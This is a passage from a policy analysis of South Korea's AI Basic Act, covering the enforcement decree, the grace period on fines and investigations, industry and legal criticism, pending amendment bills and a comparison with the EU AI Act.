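BSA asked MSIT to restore the September wording. It said the extra notice duplicated the hidden mark, contradicted the draft guideline and made little sense for a service that produces content continuously, where it is unclear what "once" refers to. MSIT kept the requirement, making this one of the few places where the decree became more demanding during the year.

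On 24 December, two days after comments closed, the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree without major changes. It again refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement, as Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). The ministry had very little time to consider the formal comments, although it had been collecting opinions on the drafts since September.

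Under the November draft, a foreign company would have needed a Korean representative if the ministry had asked it for data after an incident involving its AI service. The final decree instead requires one if the company has been fined for disobeying a suspension or corrective order, a condition that is much harder to trigger. MSIT did not accept BSA's request to count only revenue from Korean users towards the 1 trillion won threshold. It had explained in September that its revenue tests followed those in Korea's laws on information networks and personal data.

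The Assembly passed the first amendment to the Act at the end of December. The amendment mainly concerned the presidential committee and support for AI, and left the disputed duties and penalties unchanged, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, the day before it took effect, as Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) records.

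### What the grace period covers

Accounts of the grace period differ partly because MSIT widened it between September and January.

| Date | Fines | Investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | Held back; length undecided | No pause announced |
| 17 September | Held back for at least a year | Still possible, as were corrective orders |
| 29 October | More than a year under consideration | Pause under consideration |
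| 12 November | Held back for at least a year | No pause announced |
| 21 January 2026 | Held back for at least a year | Only in exceptional cases |

The October entry comes from an Assembly audit at which Hwang, the sponsor of the postponement bill, asked for about three years without investigations or fines for start-ups. Bae, by then the minister, acknowledged that investigations worried start-ups and said the ministry was considering a pause, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. In its statement of 12 November, the Ministry of Science and ICT still promised only to hold back fines and said it was consulting on the details.

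The final version of the grace period runs for at least a year from 22 January 2026, with no fixed end date. MSIT generally imposes no fines during this period and investigates only when AI has caused a serious social problem, such as deaths or human rights violations. Digital Today also lists damage to the nation. The ministry has a good deal of discretion in applying these exceptions. Many uses of high-impact AI, such as screening job applicants, could violate someone's rights without causing a public scandal, and MSIT would have to decide whether such a case was serious enough to investigate.

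Sources differ on whether the exceptions also allow fines. The International Trade Administration applies them to both investigations and fines, whereas Digital Today mentions them only for investigations. According to Yoo's account of the December announcement, the ministry would suspend fines even for serious violations. MSIT named no exceptions to its promise on fines in its November statement.

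The pause on investigations itself makes fines unlikely for most breaches, because MSIT can impose them only after a company has disobeyed an order, and it will rarely issue an order without an investigation. The pause on fines mainly affects the two breaches that MSIT can fine without first issuing an order, which concern advance notice and domestic representatives.

### Grace period or suspension

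MSIT refused to suspend the duties, but its September paper on the decree said that the grace period would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", in Min's translation. Min took this as proof that the ministry had made the law ineffective. BSA quoted it, disagreed, and asked MSIT to suspend Articles 31 to 36 outright.

BSA argued that the duties would bind companies from the first day and that officials could still demand documents, inspect offices and issue corrective orders. This would take up staff time, expose confidential information and damage a company's reputation. Companies would also have less than a month between the final decree and the start of the Act. In October, CCIA had made a more modest request, that the ministry delay enforcement for at least six months and preferably a year.

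BSA was right in December that the grace period differed from a suspension. The January announcement removed much of that difference by limiting investigations to exceptional cases, which gave CCIA roughly what it had asked for. A company that intended to ignore the Act until forced to comply would now notice little difference between the two, unless its product caused serious harm.

The difference still mattered a great deal to companies that intended to obey the law. From 22 January 2026, they had to give notices, label output and, for high-impact products, write plans and keep records. A suspension would have spared them that work. Large companies with legal departments and business customers were the most likely to comply without the threat of a fine, which may be why BSA's members cared so much about the distinction.

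A suspension would also have been more secure, because it would have required an amendment to the Act, and the Assembly would have had to vote again to shorten it. The grace period depends on MSIT's decision not to use powers it still has, so the ministry can narrow the grace period without asking the Assembly and can end it after the first year.

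## The first year in force and how it has been judged

There is no known investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act from its first ten months. MSIT investigates only exceptional cases during the grace period, and any investigation it opens might not become public. The evidence from the first year therefore consists mostly of companies' questions, lawyers' criticism and proposals to change the law.

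### What companies could not work out

*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Cho [조], 2026) reports that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 were about the transparency duties and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact, which together made up 71% of the total. The figures show which rules companies found hard to apply, but not how many were breaking them.

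Hidden marks caused particular trouble because companies that use them must still notify users at least once. Critics told Cho that this made hidden marks almost useless in practice, much as BSA had warned in 2025. A legal expert pointed out that the choice between visible and hidden marks appears in MSIT's guidelines but not in the Act, and thought it would be more efficient to make model developers, who have the technical means, add the hidden marks.

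Game companies had a similar problem with screenshots, and asked at a seminar in August whether a screenshot or recorded clip needs a label if the game contains AI-generated elements. Jung Ho-sun of the law firm Yoon & Yang thought not, according to Moon's article *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"⋯법조계 대답은* (문, 2026). Jung argued that games combine too many elements to mark them all in real time, and advised companies to put a general notice on the loading screen or in the terms of service and to keep a log of their AI use. This advice is practical but hard to reconcile with MSIT's rule that output users can download or share must itself carry the label.

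The main difficulty with high-impact AI is the phrase "significant effect". Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that people could reasonably disagree about what it covers. Sun wanted the criteria in the Act or the decree rather than in a ministry notice. Binding criteria would be slower to update, but companies could rely on them in court. The government had said in January that only Level 4 self-driving vehicles met the current criteria. The 117 enquiries suggest that many companies felt unable to rely on that statement.

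### The amendment of December 2025

The Act's first amendment, which the Assembly passed on 30 December 2025, took effect in two stages. The changes to the National AI Strategy Committee and the support for skilled staff applied from 22 January 2026. The rest needed a revised decree and started on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the draft of that decree, which MSIT published in May:

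- Public bodies must give priority consideration to AI products when they buy goods and services. An industry association confirms which products qualify, and MSIT can add others.
- The state can help people who have difficulty using AI to pay for it. This group includes disabled people, people over 65 and welfare recipients, and the draft added job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region, among others.
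- Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with MSIT's permission and receive state support.
- Ministries can ask for investment in AI start-ups from a state-backed venture fund.

The amendment also requires the government to let people who have difficulty using AI take part in policymaking. This partly answers Yang's objection that welfare claimants were not guaranteed a voice. But the new category is based on access to AI, so it does not cover everyone whom an AI system might wrongly refuse a benefit or a job.

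Public bodies already had to favour high-impact products that had undergone a human rights impact assessment, and this was the main reason for a company to do one. If the purchasing rule now gives priority to AI products in general, companies may have less reason to do an assessment.

### Nine bills in six weeks

Lawmakers filed nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026) describes eight of them in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

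| Aim | Sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Kim Sung-won (People Power Party) | Let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety |
| Security | Kim Hyun (Democratic Party) | Make companies limit in advance what AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems |
| Security | Chae Hyun-il (Democratic Party) | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI |
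| Legal certainty for companies | Lee Hoon-gi (Democratic Party) | State that companies may train AI on data that is not personal |
| Legal certainty for companies | Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party) | Exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling |
| Legal certainty for companies | Ahn Cheol-soo (People Power Party) | Make developers add machine-readable marks and service providers add labels that people can see |
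| Protection of people | Jeon Jong-deok (Progressive Party) | Treat AI that significantly affects job assignments and personnel management as high-impact |
| Protection of people | Not named | Add children and teenagers to the groups that AI policy must protect |

By early August, seven of the nine bills were before the science and ICT committee, and the other two were open for public comment. As in 2024, the main parties did not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation. Kim Woo-young's bill would add the exception for small edits that BSA wanted and MSIT had left out of the decree. As Ahn Se-jun describes them, none of the eight bills would raise the maximum fine or give victims a new way to claim compensation.

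Kim Sung-won's bill preceded a wider argument about the most powerful models. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers submit to outside evaluation whenever their models reached certain levels of ability. Yoon (윤, 2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, compares this with the Korean Act, which already places safety duties on models above a threshold. The similarity is limited because the Act's threshold depends partly on training computation instead of solely on what a model can do, and developers assess their own risks and send MSIT the results.

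MSIT had also not finished the rules for meeting these duties, though both sets had applied to companies since January. It published draft notices on high-impact AI in March and high-performance AI in July, but neither was final by 29 October, according to Park Dong-hae's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박, 2026).

### A bank that "provides" no AI

At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described a gap in the Act's definitions. Kim Dong-won reports the argument in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026).

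A bank that builds its own AI system to screen loan applications could argue that it is not an AI developer, because it provides only loans and keeps the AI to itself, and not an AI-using operator, because no other company provided the system. It would then have no duties under the Act, even though the Act lists loan decisions as high-impact. It would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang pointed out that applicants need to know this before they can challenge a result or seek redress.

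Kang did not endorse this reading, but said the wording left room for it and the definitions should rule it out. The decree may give the bank a second argument, because it exempts companies from notice and labelling duties when they use AI only for internal business. A court might well find that refusing a customer a loan is not purely internal.

A bank that bought the system would probably not be an operator either, because MSIT's guidelines treat a hospital that uses AI on its patients as a user. But the company that sold the system would have to manage its risks, document how it works and design it for human oversight. When the bank builds the system itself, there is no seller, so on this reading nobody has those duties. Large banks would benefit most, because they can afford to develop their own systems.

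Industry was asking for internal tools to be exempt at about the same time. The Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which speaks for big business, announced on 29 October that it had sent 19 requests to MSIT. Park Dong-hae reports that the first concerned AI that companies build for their own staff and affiliates. The FKI said the Act is unclear about whether these companies are operators. It wanted ordinary internal tools to be treated differently from commercial services, and sharing within a corporate group to count as internal if the companies meet security conditions.

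The FKI's request excludes high-impact AI, so it does not directly conflict with Kang's. The Assembly could satisfy both by making the duties depend on whom a system affects rather than on who operates it. This would exempt a tool that summarises documents for employees but not one that rejects loan applicants. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook makes a similar distinction in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), a column advising companies to list all the AI they use.

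The case is harder when a loan officer uses an AI score but makes the final decision. Under MSIT's guideline, real human review generally keeps a system out of the high-impact category, so the FKI's exemption would cover it and the applicant would be told nothing. Kang said that human involvement does not settle the question, because someone must still establish how much the score influenced the decision. Kang also found it unclear whether the high-impact category includes insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions other than hiring. Kang said some companies were considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact.

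### The FKI's other requests

The FKI also wanted a narrower definition of generative AI. The Act's definition covers systems that produce output by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data. The FKI feared that this could include systems that only calculate a score or probability, which would then need notices and labels. The request is reasonable, since labeling a credit score as AI-generated does little to stop anyone from mistaking a fake for the real thing. But the change would remove one reason to tell loan applicants about the AI, so it would be safer to close the gap that Kang described first.

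The FKI also asked for a change that would reduce what the public can see. Companies that provide high-impact AI must post the main points of their safety measures, but the FKI argued that so much of this is sensitive technical information that little remains to publish. It proposed instead requiring developers to give the information to the companies that use their systems, which they now only have to make an effort to do. Those companies would learn more, but patients and job applicants would lose one of the few sources of information that the Act gives them. MSIT could require developers to share the information with those companies and still keep the public summary.

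The FKI also asked MSIT to make companies responsible for the risks when they turn a general-purpose system into a high-impact one. MSIT's guidelines already treat such a company as a developer, but don't make clear whether the original model maker also has duties. For drug companies, the FKI wanted MSIT to state that AI used to predict toxicity before human trials is not high-impact.

### Agents, platforms and redress

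AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases for a user, raise problems that the Act hardly addresses. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that an agent may take many steps in a short time, which makes it hard to tell which step caused an accident. Kim Dong-won reports that Jung wanted clear roles for developers and operators, and records from which investigators could reconstruct what happened. Jung also thought the rules should consider who is responsible when a model is sound when its developer supplies it but becomes faulty after an update or further training.

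Human oversight is difficult for the same reason. Checking an agent's work only at the end may be too late to prevent harm, but approving every step may take as much work as doing the task. Jung suggested separating actions that need approval in advance from those an agent may take alone. The Act requires human oversight only for high-impact AI, so the requirement may not cover an agent that books the wrong flight or spends a user's savings.

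Jung also found that the Act does not deal adequately with compensation, and called for discussion of how to connect it with existing liability law and insurance. Civil society groups have made similar points since 2023, but Jung wanted the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before legislating.

Another speaker, Park Ji-yeon of Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out that the records create a privacy problem. An agent's log may contain information about people who have no contract with the company, and consent alone may not be enough to make it lawful to keep. Park also noted that social media and streaming platforms have no clear duty to preserve AI labels, and wanted a separate law to impose one, as Hong (홍, 2026) reports in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야"*. Without such a duty, a label can disappear where most people see the picture or video.

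### Fines and victims

The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, published a critical assessment of the Act in July. It found the definition of high-impact AI still unclear and the maximum fine of 30 million won too low to matter to most medium-sized and large companies. It also noted that the planned AI Policy Center did not yet exist. The think tank recommended enforcing the Act in stages, with higher penalties, instead of a longer grace period.

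The Stimson Center's main example was Grok, the chatbot made by the American company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The Center argued that the Act would not protect the victims, since it would only require a label on the images and fine xAI if the label was missing. This probably overstates the penalty, since Shin & Kim interprets the Act as allowing MSIT to fine xAI only if the company disobeyed an order to add the label.

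Other Korean laws give victims some protection by making it a crime to create sexual deepfakes and, since 2024, to view them. These laws apply to the people who make and watch the images, but the Grok case raised the question of what the company supplying the tool should have to do. The AI Basic Act bans no uses of AI, so it adds little beyond labels. The EU has gone further, with a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo (이 and 남, 2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*.

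### Comparison with the EU

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI, the nearest equivalent to Korea's high-impact rules. The dates in Stimson's paper are therefore outdated, so the table uses the newer ones from Lee and Nam.

| | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling duties | Since 22 January 2026 | Since 2 August 2026; existing systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
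| High-impact or high-risk AI | Since 22 January 2026 | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring; from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices |
| Highest possible fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | At least €35 million (about $41 million) |
| Fines in practice | On hold until at least 22 January 2027 | Available for breaches of the rules already in force |

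Because of the EU's delay, Korea's duties on high-impact AI started almost two years before Europe's. But Korean companies have had little to fear from them so far, because the category is narrow and MSIT is holding off on fines.

EU regulators can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover for breaking the labelling rules. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, that would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum of 30 million won.

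The labelling rules also differ. The EU requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content in general, plus visible labels on deepfakes and some texts about public affairs. Korea lets companies choose between the two, except for realistic fakes. A Korean company that puts only a small logo on its AI-generated cartoons may therefore comply at home but not in Europe. In *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요"*, Kim Mi-jung (김, 2026) reports that Jung Won-jun, a researcher at the law firm Lee & Ko, warned that Korean firms could end up having to do development and compliance work twice.

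Jung Won-jun wanted developers to add machine-readable marks, service providers to inform users and platforms to preserve the marks. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would make the first two changes. Kim Mi-jung also interviewed Kang, who thought it more urgent to state which uses are exempt, such as translation and spelling correction. Kang's proposal would help more companies straight away, because many never sell in Europe. Choi Kyung-jin of Gachon University expected the EU's rules to have little immediate effect in Korea, but told Lee and Nam that the government might draw on those rules when it revised its own on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

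### Government plans and the end of the grace period

The government has chosen to revise the Act and the rules under it rather than write many new laws. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation, as Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Lawmakers and the government had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The framework tells ministries to amend the Act or other existing laws first, and to clarify companies' current duties rather than add new ones. It allows rapid legislation if AI misuse threatens people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it.

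Defence and national security are an exception because the Act does not cover them. The committee wants to consider a separate law for them, as the science minister suggested in 2024. The framework is a guide for ministries, so members of the Assembly can still propose any bill.

MSIT has its own plan for revising the Act. A study group formed in March had met 49 times by mid-November, and the ministry intended to present the results at a public hearing in December. Hong reports that the plan mainly changes who has duties under the Act, the subject of both Kang's criticism and the FKI's first request. MSIT considers the debate on AI agents too immature for legislation and will start with safety guidelines. The broadcasting and communications regulator is working separately on a law to protect users of AI that is not high-impact.

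The ministry is also rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish them by mid-2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The new guidelines may reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport, but they will not give companies the binding criteria that Sun asked for.

There is no known decision on whether the grace period will continue after 22 January 2027. The period has no fixed end date, so MSIT can keep holding back fines without formally extending it. MSIT has good reason to wait before penalising breaches of the high-impact duties, because it may still be changing the guidelines and the definition of an operator in the first half of 2027. The duty of large foreign companies to appoint a Korean representative depends mostly on revenue and user numbers, and MSIT can fine a company for breaching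 it without first issuing an order. If MSIT enforces the Act in stages, as Stimson recommends, it could start with this duty.
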